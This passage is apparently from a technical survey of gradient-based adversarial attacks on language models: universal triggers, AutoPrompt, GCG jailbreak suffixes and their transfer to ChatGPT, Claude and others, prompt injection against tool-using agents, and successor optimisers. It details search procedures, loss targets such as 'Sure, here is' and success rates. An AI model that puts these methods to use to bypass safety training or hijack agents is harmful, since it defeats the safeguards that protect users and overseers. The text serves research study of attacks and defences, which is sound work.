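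| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. Adding "sad" moved most entailment examples to neutral, which is easier to defend, because a careful person might also choose neutral if the first sentence doesn't mention anyone's mood. Adding "championship" had the same effect, which is harder to justify.

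The word "nobody" works because of a quirk in the training data. Wallace and colleagues measured how closely each word goes with each label by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

If 1% of the sentences contain a word and a third are labeled "contradiction", the two would occur together by chance in 0.33% of sentences. If they occur together in 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. In SNLI, "nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word, and the models had learned to predict contradiction almost whenever it appeared. An attacker could have found such words by counting, without gradients. Adding just "no", another word with a high PMI, cut DA's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%.

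The triggers were less effective on the contradiction examples, probably because the models associate entailment with words shared between the two sentences, and a fixed trigger can't add shared words to every pair.

Language models that grade answers have shown a comparable weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrongly accepted as correct up to 35% of responses that consisted only of punctuation, such as a colon.

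For question answering, the team used SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. They put a trigger containing a false answer at the start of the paragraph, kept that answer fixed, and searched for the words around it. The false answer to every "where" question, for example, was "new york", and to every "when" question "january 2014". An attack counted as a success only if the model selected exactly that phrase. They built the triggers on a model called BiDAF and then tried them on others:

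| Question type | BiDAF, false answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | Transfer to QANet | Transfer to an ELMo version of BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% |
| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% |

The words around the false answer evidently matter, and they work with other answers too. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" gave a success rate of 49.2% on BiDAF. The models seem to select a phrase of the right type in a familiar setting. When the team cut each question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions, well above anything in the table. That figure comes from the ELMo version, after the team tested which words they could delete from the trigger to improve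 its success on that version.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, writes text instead of choosing a label or a phrase, so the attack needed a different target. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made GPT-2 likely to produce similar statements. The result was a nonsensical string of the kind that a perplexity filter can flag. Of 100 samples generated from it, 63% contained explicit racism. One word in the string named a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of samples. The team found the trigger using the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, but it also produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from a version three times as large.

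GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger had no refusals to overcome. But later attacks on chatbots used much of the same method, in which the attacker chooses some output text and searches for input tokens that make it more probable.

### The same search as a way to write prompts

A year later, Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh, two members of the same team, helped adapt the search to find tokens that make a model give the right answer. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used these tokens to test what BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, had learned from predicting hidden words, without training them further on each task.

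AutoPrompt turns a task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. For film reviews, it places the review first, then a few trigger tokens, then a blank. It adds up the probabilities of filling the blank with words that stand for "positive", does the same for "negative", and takes the larger sum as the answer. The same trigger tokens serve for every review. To improve them, AutoPrompt scores each candidate w by

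e_w · ∇ log p(correct label)

and runs the model on the best-scoring ones. This is the estimate from the trigger attack with its sign reversed, because AutoPrompt raises a probability instead of lowering a loss. It also leaves out the old token's embedding, which is the same for every candidate and so can't affect their order.

AutoPrompt's prompts worked better than hand-written ones. RoBERTa classified 85.2% of film reviews correctly with the prompt "this movie was" followed by a blank, and 91.4% with the best prompt from the search, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" followed by a blank. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. When completing facts, such as a person's place of birth, BERT's first choice was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt, 31.1% with hand-written prompts, and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier automated method.

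A prompt tuned on labelled examples might contain the answers instead of eliciting them from the model, so Shin and colleagues barred names and known answers from the triggers in the fact-completion test. They also found that when some labels were much more common than others, the search tended to produce prompts that favoured the common label. On two other tasks, including recognising paraphrases, neither AutoPrompt nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance.

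The attack and the prompt writer differ mainly in which output the loss favors, so progress on one tends to help the other. Su and colleagues have since used the gradient estimate to write passages that a search system returns for many unrelated questions. A single passage planted among 10,000 reached the top 20 results for 81% of test questions on one system, 15 percentage points more than with HotFlip's usual search. As a defense, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate to choose word changes that would make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy. Cardoso and colleagues use it to find out what individual features inside a model respond to.

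### Do triggers transfer to aligned models?

Wallace and colleagues found some transfer between models on every task they tried, but those models were trained on the same data and had no safety training. The 2023 paper that introduced GCG reported that triggers built on open chatbots also worked on commercial ones, which led to a belief that such triggers work almost everywhere. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested that belief on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

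They used GCG to build 20-token triggers on single models or small groups of models, then added the triggers to harmful requests put to other models. They measured how much the share of harmful answers rose. For example, if a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests without the trigger and 35% with it, the rise is 25 percentage points.

The results depended heavily on how a model had learned to refuse. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were trained with preference optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Triggers built on groups of models without this training, the same groups that had worked well in the GCG paper, produced no average rise on three of the six. Triggers didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2's chat model.

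Other models had learned to refuse only by imitating examples of good answers, and these were far easier to attack. Meade and colleagues made one by training a base Llama 2 model on the chat version's answers. Without a trigger, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests, averaged over five safety tests, which was a lower rate than one of the Starling models. Yet GCG found effective triggers for it within the first few steps, so a low rate of harmful answers on ordinary tests gave little indication of how well a model would resist a search for triggers. For several of the imitation-trained models, triggers built on 25 requests also worked on new requests about different subjects.

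The preference-trained models may be less resistant than their near-zero scores suggest. Each search stopped after at most 24 hours, and many searches against these models had found nothing by then. Triggers built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model raised that model's harmful answers by only 4 points on average, because two of the three failed on every request they were built for. A trigger that doesn't work on its own model is a poor test of transfer, and a better search might have found stronger ones. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the reported transfer to the commercial GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG reliably finds widely transferable triggers, but not that such triggers exist. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), drops "not universal" from the title and calls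 the triggers "not consistently transferable".

A larger set of searches supports that more cautious wording. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the hardest of the four to attack, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. A better predictor was how far the suffix shifted the model's internal activity away from the pattern that normally separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

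## Optimised suffixes against chatbots: Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a search algorithm that finds a string of tokens that, when added after a request, makes a chatbot answer instead of refusing. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced it. People were already jailbreaking chatbots with hand-written role-plays, but automatic searches had mostly failed against models with safety training. GCG's suffixes worked on open models, and some also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial products whose weights the team did not have.

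The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix, normally 20 tokens long. The suffix doesn't have to mean anything, though it sometimes contains readable fragments. The method has three main parts, all with precedents in earlier work: a target sequence in which the model agrees to the request, a gradient-guided search over tokens, and joint optimisation of one suffix across many requests and several models.

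### Getting the model to start with "Sure"

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to write poems, and a user asks for a poem about rain. GCG's target sequence would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to start its reply with these words. The attacker expects that a model that has begun by agreeing will go on to comply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) links this target to an existing trick, prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Someone who controls only the user's message can't write those words, so GCG searches for a message that makes the model write them.

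A longer or shorter target would work less well. If the target were a complete poem, the search would have to force one particular wording when many others would do, and the suffix would suit only that request. If the target were just "Sure", the suffix could produce it by changing the subject, for example with an instruction to forget the poem and tell a joke. Repeating the request in the target prevents this.

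The attacker measures progress with the token-forcing loss, the negative log probability of the target sequence given the whole input x:

L(x) = −log p(target | x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … ]

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. Take a target cut down to three tokens, "Sure", a comma and "here". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole target has a probability of 0.0144 and the loss is 4.24. The word "Sure" alone accounts for 3.91 of that. Once the model has written "Sure", the other two tokens are likely anyway, so a suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.30 brings the loss down to 1.53.

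### Searching 640,000 swaps

Llama 2 and Vicuna, the main open models in the study, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens. Changing one token of a 20-token suffix therefore gives about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possibilities. Running the model on each of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start with a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks.
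2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get a gradient for every vocabulary entry at every position of the suffix.
3. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all.
4. Draw 512 swaps from the shortlist at random, run the model on each altered suffix, and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss and go back to step 2, for 500 rounds.

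A full run tests 256,000 altered suffixes, which is 40% of what a single exhaustive round would need.

Step 4 is there for the same reason as in the trigger attack: the gradient's estimates are often wrong. Suppose the suffix for the rain poem has a loss of 4.24, and three of the swaps that GCG draws come out like this (all numbers invented):

| Swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Actual loss |
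|---|---|---|
| Position 3 to "maple" | 1.90 | 4.60 |
| Position 17 to "verse" | 2.70 | 3.85 |
| Position 12 to "kindly" | 3.10 | 1.53 |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "maple" and end up with a worse suffix than before. GCG chooses "kindly", which is ranked last of the three by gradient. GCG draws swaps at random from the shortlist, so any given swap, even the one ranked first, has only about a one in ten chance of being tested in a round. In the paper's pseudocode, GCG accepts the best swap of the round even if it makes the suffix worse, so the loss can rise.

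GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in how it distributes each round's tests. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and runs all the tests there, whereas GCG spreads the same number over all the positions. In the toy case, AutoPrompt would have missed "kindly" if it had picked position 3. Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor, but it made a large difference in their results.

The search works with tokens, but the attacker has to submit text, so the model may receive different tokens from the ones the attacker tested. For example, if the search puts "lo" next to "w", the text reads "low", which the tokenizer may turn into a single token. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, therefore convert each candidate to text and back, and discard it if the tokens change.

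### One suffix for many requests

To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the losses for several requests, each with its own target sequence, and looks for token swaps that lower the total. It scales the gradients first so that no single request dominates the shortlist of swaps. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which worked better than optimising for all of them from the start.

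GCG can optimise a suffix against several models in the same way. If the models share a tokenizer, as the versions of Vicuna do, their gradients correspond to the same vocabulary entries and can be added together.

### The results on open models

Zou and colleagues made a benchmark, AdvBench, because the existing ones tested tasks such as judging reviews. It has 500 harmful strings, on average 16 tokens long, and 500 harmful instructions. An attack succeeds on a string only if the model outputs it exactly, and on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

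The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt at 500 rounds each. The last two columns show results for a single suffix per model and method, optimised on 25 instructions and then tested on 100 new ones.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single instructions | The 25 instructions | 100 new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
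| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, never produced an exact string. On Vicuna, which is easy to attack, AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on new instructions. GCG did better than the other methods on harder problems, which included producing exact strings and almost any task on Llama 2.

Oddly, the shared suffix for Llama 2 did better on its 25 instructions (88%) than suffixes each tailored to one instruction (56%). The 88% comes from a single suffix, so luck may have played a large part, as the failures among Meade and colleagues' Llama 2 triggers suggest.

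### Transfer to ChatGPT, Claude and PaLM

For the commercial models, the team made two suffixes on Vicuna's 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and a third that also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tried these on 388 new instructions. For comparison, they also sent the instructions alone, and with a plain request to start the answer with "Sure, here's". The paper's table of transfer results gives these success rates:

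| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
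| Any of the four succeeds | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The paper's text differs in places. It gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, for example.)

People usually quote the last row, which allows up to four tries per instruction. The PaLM 2 results were scored even more leniently, because the team checked eight answers for each input and counted a success if any of them worked. But no single suffix succeeded more than 48% of the time on any of these models. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often asked what the user meant.

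One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded with the suffix attached. In many cases, asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was enough.

Optimising for longer did not always help. In a run on four models, the success rate against black-box models rose during the first half and fell during the second, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slowly. By then the suffix was probably overfitting to Vicuna and Guanaco.

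### Did the suffixes transfer because Vicuna copied ChatGPT?

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it something like a copy of GPT-3.5. Work on image classifiers had already shown that attacks pass more easily between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues suggested that this could explain why GPT-3.5 did so badly, and that the low figure for Claude 2 might mean only that nobody had attacked a copy of Claude. Their proposed test was to make such copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether transfer improved. (Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter messages before they reached the model, which may have lowered its figure.)

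One result in the paper suggests a possible answer. Suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate against a group of black-box models, but that average doesn't show whether success improved against Claude specifically.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran something close to the proposed test on open models. They first measured how similar the models were to each other. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly. Each prompt forms a pair with each of these neighbours, and the similarity of two models is the number of pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of each prompt, their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

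They then trained a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse, but the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained this way on answers from Google's Gemma 2, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours to 59. In all three teacher–student pairs, the suffixes GCG found on the student after this training worked better on the teacher than those it found before.

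This is good evidence that copying a model's ordinary answers also copies some of its weaknesses. An attacker could copy a commercial model this way by asking it thousands of innocent questions. Attacks can also transfer without copying. Angell and colleagues tested a fixed set of 33 jailbreak methods on 20 open models. They found no very similar pair of models with poor transfer, but attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs.

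*SALSA* (2026) found similar evidence. It trained a generator on GCG-type suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, then tested it against models that were not used to produce the training set, including Vicuna and Llama-2-13B-Chat. Its suffixes matched or beat those from methods that had optimised directly on a close relative of the target. The paper concludes that optimised suffixes share a structure that doesn't depend on any one model's safety training.

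Suffixes don't necessarily transfer between chatbots that share a base model. Vicuna and Llama 2's chat model started from the same one, yet *AmpleGCG* (2024) found that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B transferred poorly to Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that none of the attacks built on Vicuna worked on Llama 2, while 24% of those built on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to affect transfer more than the starting weights do.

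What the suffixes have in common may be their effect on the model's internal signals for refusal. Ball and colleagues measured this effect along the *refusal direction*, which is the average internal activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If v is this direction, and a is the activity at the end of the user's message, a suffix's push is

push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v

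If a request scores 4.0 along the refusal direction on its own and 1.5 with a suffix, the suffix's push is 2.5. To test whether a larger push causes more transfer, Ball and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards a larger push, and attacked Llama 3.2, a small model that resists attacks well. At the best setting, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, a relative gain of 55% but a success rate of only 2.1%. If two models separate harmful from harmless requests in similar ways, a suffix that pushes one away from refusal could also push the other away.

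### Which tokens matter, and where to put them

GCG fixes the length of the suffix in advance, so some of its tokens might be unnecessary. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that scales its embedding, and adjusts the weights during the search. A penalty on large weights pushes each token's weight towards 0 unless the token helps to lower the loss. The method deletes tokens whose weights fall too low, and puts them back if the loss rises as a result.

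Mask-GCG removed very few tokens, averaging 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (a little over two), though one suffix shrank from 30 tokens to 18. Punctuation and small grammatical words tended to get low weights, while words with more content got high ones. Success rates moved by up to ten points in either direction, but with 50 requests per test that is within the margin of error. The shorter suffixes cut search time by about 17%.

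So most of the tokens in a GCG suffix contribute something, and their position matters as well. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised the added tokens either in front of the request or after it, with 100 AdvBench requests per model and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Tokens in front | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
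| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

Placing the tokens at the end of the request worked better against four of the five models, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen was clearly more vulnerable to tokens placed before the request.

Moving finished suffixes to the front had its largest effect on transfer to Vicuna. Of the attacks built on Llama 2, 24% worked on Vicuna in their original position, and 73% worked in at least one of the two positions. Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. That seems right, but trying both positions also gives the attacker a second try. Vicuna also answered about half of the requests (48% to 54%) when they followed a string optimised for the front position, whichever of the other four models the string was optimised on. A good part of the effect may therefore come from having any odd text in front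 of the request. A test with random tokens would help to settle this.

The position of the adversarial tokens also complicates one explanation of how suffixes work. A model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation, and earlier studies found that successful suffixes receive a lot of attention in the later layers. Eddoubi and colleagues found this too, but when the tokens came before the request, most layers of Llama 2 still attended mainly to the request, and the jailbreak succeeded anyway.

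Attackers can also split the tokens up, as in *SlotGCG* (2026), which inserts them at chosen places throughout the request. Insertions optimised on Vicuna-7B with 50 instructions also worked on most new instructions and on other models. The paper describes the success rates as comparable to or higher than those of the original GCG.

### GCG on newer open models

A common shortcut for judging an attack is to count any reply without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this shortcut with GPT-4o's judgement of whether the reply was harmful. The shortcut was useless for the third model tested, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, because its written reasoning seldom contains stock refusals.

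| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, judged by GPT-4o | Coding requests, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | 12.3% |

About a third of the apparent successes on Qwen and about 40% of those on Llama failed the stricter test. Older GCG results scored by checking for refusal phrases may be inflated in the same way. The 2023 figures for exact strings can't be, because an attempt counted as a success only if the model produced the string.

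The table is weak evidence for Tan and colleagues' view that larger models resist GCG better. The three models come from different developers, and the search tested only 100 candidates per round for 200 rounds, less than a tenth of the number in the original set-up. A larger model may just need a longer search. Among the five models of about seven billion parameters that Eddoubi and colleagues attacked, success rates ranged from 11% to 94%, so something other than size must account for most of that variation.

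*AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar spread using the original search settings, with 77% on Mistral and only 5% on Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes the difference to Meta's reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits Meade and colleagues' finding that models trained this way were the hardest to attack.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the rates were higher on coding requests because a reasoning model checks whether a request is harmful, and harm is harder to spot in a programming task. The coding requests, which GPT-4o wrote, may also have been milder, since many scripts have legitimate uses.

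### From small open models to commercial ones

GPT-3.5 has remained highly vulnerable to GCG. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested the attack on six models, and GCG's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 in 98.3% of single tries, about as often as on Vicuna (97.0%). They worked on GPT-4o in 12.7% of tries and on Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.3%. Repeated tries raised those two figures only to 15% and 2%. The similar rates for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna fit the copying explanation, though GPT-3.5 was also highly vulnerable to two other attacks in the same comparison.

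A stronger search on the source model didn't make suffixes transfer better. I-GCG, a successor to GCG, had a 100% success rate on every model in Mu and colleagues' direct tests. In CASCADE's comparison, it averaged 12.5% per try across the six models, while plain GCG averaged 43.3%.

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer to commercial models from 2025 in a different setting, prompt injection against agents. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send email or move money. The attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, and puts 15 optimised tokens on each side of it. GCG's target is again a statement of agreement, such as "I will send the email", but the attack counts as a success only if the agent carries out the action. In a smaller trial on office tasks, attacks with tokens on both sides succeeded about 14% of the time, compared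 with 8% when the same number of tokens all came before the instruction and 3% when they all came after it.

On Qwen3-4B, the small model used for the search, the two-sided attack succeeded in 23.0% of attempts when optimised for one task and 24.1% when optimised for many. For the transfer test, the team took 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, kept only searches that had produced at least some successes on Qwen3-4B, and tried the resulting injections on other models:

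| Model | Optimised for one task | Optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The figures drop steeply outside the Qwen family. The Qwen figures may also overstate the optimised tokens' effect, because the planted plain-English instruction succeeded without them in 20% to 25% of attempts in two of the four simulated environments.

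These results suggest that a string optimised on one small open model is unlikely to work on a leading commercial system of 2025, but they don't rule out transfer from a better source model. Hofer and colleagues used a single four-billion-parameter model, whereas the 2023 attack used up to four models at once. Nobody in these studies first trained the source model on the commercial model's answers, which Angell and colleagues' results suggest would help.

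The search itself may also have been weak. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with randomly picked tokens and changed nothing else, the attack on Qwen3-4B did at least as well, succeeding in about 33% of attempts compared with 25% with the original shortlist. In that setting, the gradient contributed little or nothing, and GCG found good tokens through the exact tests in step 4.

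## Thirty-three suffix optimisers compared, and new ones designed by AI agents

By 2026, researchers had published dozens of algorithms that do the same job as GCG, and most of the papers reported an improvement on it. These claims are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, budget and test of success, and some of the tests are too easy. On Vicuna, for example, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 98% for GCG and 100% for five other methods, including its own.

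*Claudini* (2026) compared 33 methods on a single test, giving each the same computing budget. The researchers then had AI agents design new methods, and the best of these had a lower average loss than any of the 33.

All the methods look for a short string of tokens that makes a model write a given target sequence. They fall into three families. Discrete methods, such as GCG, work on real tokens and swap one or a few at a time. Continuous relaxations let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, which the attacker can adjust by tiny amounts and convert into real tokens later. Gradient-free methods try changes and measure their effects.

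### Better swaps: TAO, MAC and I-GCG

The discrete family goes back to Wallace and colleagues' 2019 trigger search, listed in the results below as UAT. Many newer discrete methods are designed to produce a better shortlist than GCG's.

TAO does this by separating two things that GCG's ranking mixes together. GCG multiplies the gradient by the change in embedding that a swap would cause. The result can be large because the swap moves the embedding in the right direction, or because it moves the embedding a long way. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), and three candidates for one position look like this (numbers invented):

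| Candidate | Change in embedding | Predicted fall in loss | Cosine similarity with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| maple | (3, 4) | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| verse | (2, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| drizzle | (1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.995 |

GCG ranks "maple" first because its step is long. But most of that step is perpendicular to the gradient, and predictions from a gradient tend to get worse with distance. TAO first keeps the candidates with the highest cosine similarity, say the top two here. It then draws from these at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of the predicted falls divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, "verse" has an 88% chance and "drizzle" 12%. The rest of the round works as in GCG.

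TAO also changes the loss to penalise refusals that follow an agreeable opening. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on every request against three open models, including Llama 2, where GCG succeeded on 54%.

MAC ranks tokens by a running average of gradients from successive rounds instead of the latest gradient alone, so one misleading gradient affects the ranking less.

Two different algorithms are called I-GCG. *Claudini* uses the name for the method introduced by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, and it has that meaning below. (This is a different Li from the author of BERT-Attack.) Xu and colleagues use the name for a method by Jia and colleagues that varies the target sequence and can change several tokens at once, which *Claudini* calls MC-GCG. The I-GCG that succeeded every time in Mu and colleagues' tests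 is probably Jia's, since Jia's also scored 100% on all three of Xu and colleagues' models.

Li and colleagues tried to improve the gradient that guides the search. Each block of a language model computes a correction and adds it to its input, so a signal can pass through the correction or bypass it. In Llama 2, the gradients along these two routes conflicted in most blocks, and the bypass carried most of the suffix's effect on the loss. Their method therefore halves the gradient that comes through the corrections. This raised the share of attacks in which Llama 2 wrote the exact target from 54% to 72%, and a second technique, which uses activity in the middle layers as a guide, raised it to 87%. When they reduced the gradient along the bypass instead, the share fell to zero.

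The gradient doesn't have to be exact, however. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activity. On Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded on 50.9% of one set of requests with predicted gradients and 49.4% with real ones. Where the attacks worked at all, using predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. The attacker still needs real gradients to fit the formula and must refit it for each model.

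### Mixtures of tokens: GBDA, PEZ, PGD and ADC

An attacker who runs the model can feed it an embedding that is 99% "rain" and 1% "sun", although no such token exists. Continuous relaxations optimise over such mixtures with ordinary gradient descent. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) built GBDA on this idea and tested it on classifiers in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*.

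GBDA keeps a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. GBDA aims to find scores for which tokens drawn at random from these probabilities usually form a successful attack. But a small change to a score usually leaves the drawn token the same, so the loss can't be used to decide which scores to raise.

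The Gumbel-softmax gets around this problem. It adds random noise *g* to each score, divides by a temperature *T*, and takes a softmax of the result. For one position, the weight on token *j* is

weight(j) = exp((Θ_j + g_j) / T) / sum over all tokens v of exp((Θ_v + g_v) / T)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the highest noisy score would select each token with exactly its softmax probability. The formula replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a smooth one.

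For example, a vocabulary of "rain", "sun" and "snow" might have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the noise in one draw is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the noisy scores are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3, so "sun" is selected because its score is the highest.

| Temperature | Weight on "rain" | Weight on "sun" | Weight on "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
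| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature the mixture is nearly a single token, while at a higher one it's a blend of tokens whose weights all change smoothly with the scores.

GBDA then averages the tokens' embeddings using these weights. If "rain" is (1, 0), "sun" is (0, 1) and "snow" is (1, 1), the mixture at temperature 1 is (0.45, 0.63). The model runs on these mixtures, the backward pass computes how each score in Θ affects the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the scores. After many updates with fresh noise, GBDA samples versions of the text made of real tokens from the final probabilities until one fools the model.

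Because every step is smooth, Guo and colleagues could add penalties for clumsy wording and for drifting from the original meaning. Their attack cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, which had no access to the weights, had cut accuracy to 10.6% on the same task.

GBDA did much worse against chatbots. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point to a likely reason in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. The temperature makes each noisy draw nearly a single token, but nothing forces the underlying probabilities to concentrate on one token. An attack may then depend on a mix of tokens that no single draw reproduces.

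Their own method, PGD, adjusts the weights directly and controls how spread out they are. A gradient step might turn a position's three weights into 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, which no longer make a valid mixture. PGD moves them to the nearest valid one by subtracting 0.15 from each and setting negative results to zero. This gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third token drops out entirely. A second adjustment pushes the weights further towards a single token. In one example, the options per position fell from about 65,000 to around ten. After every update, PGD also takes the heaviest token at each position and tests the resulting real string instead of relying on the mixture.

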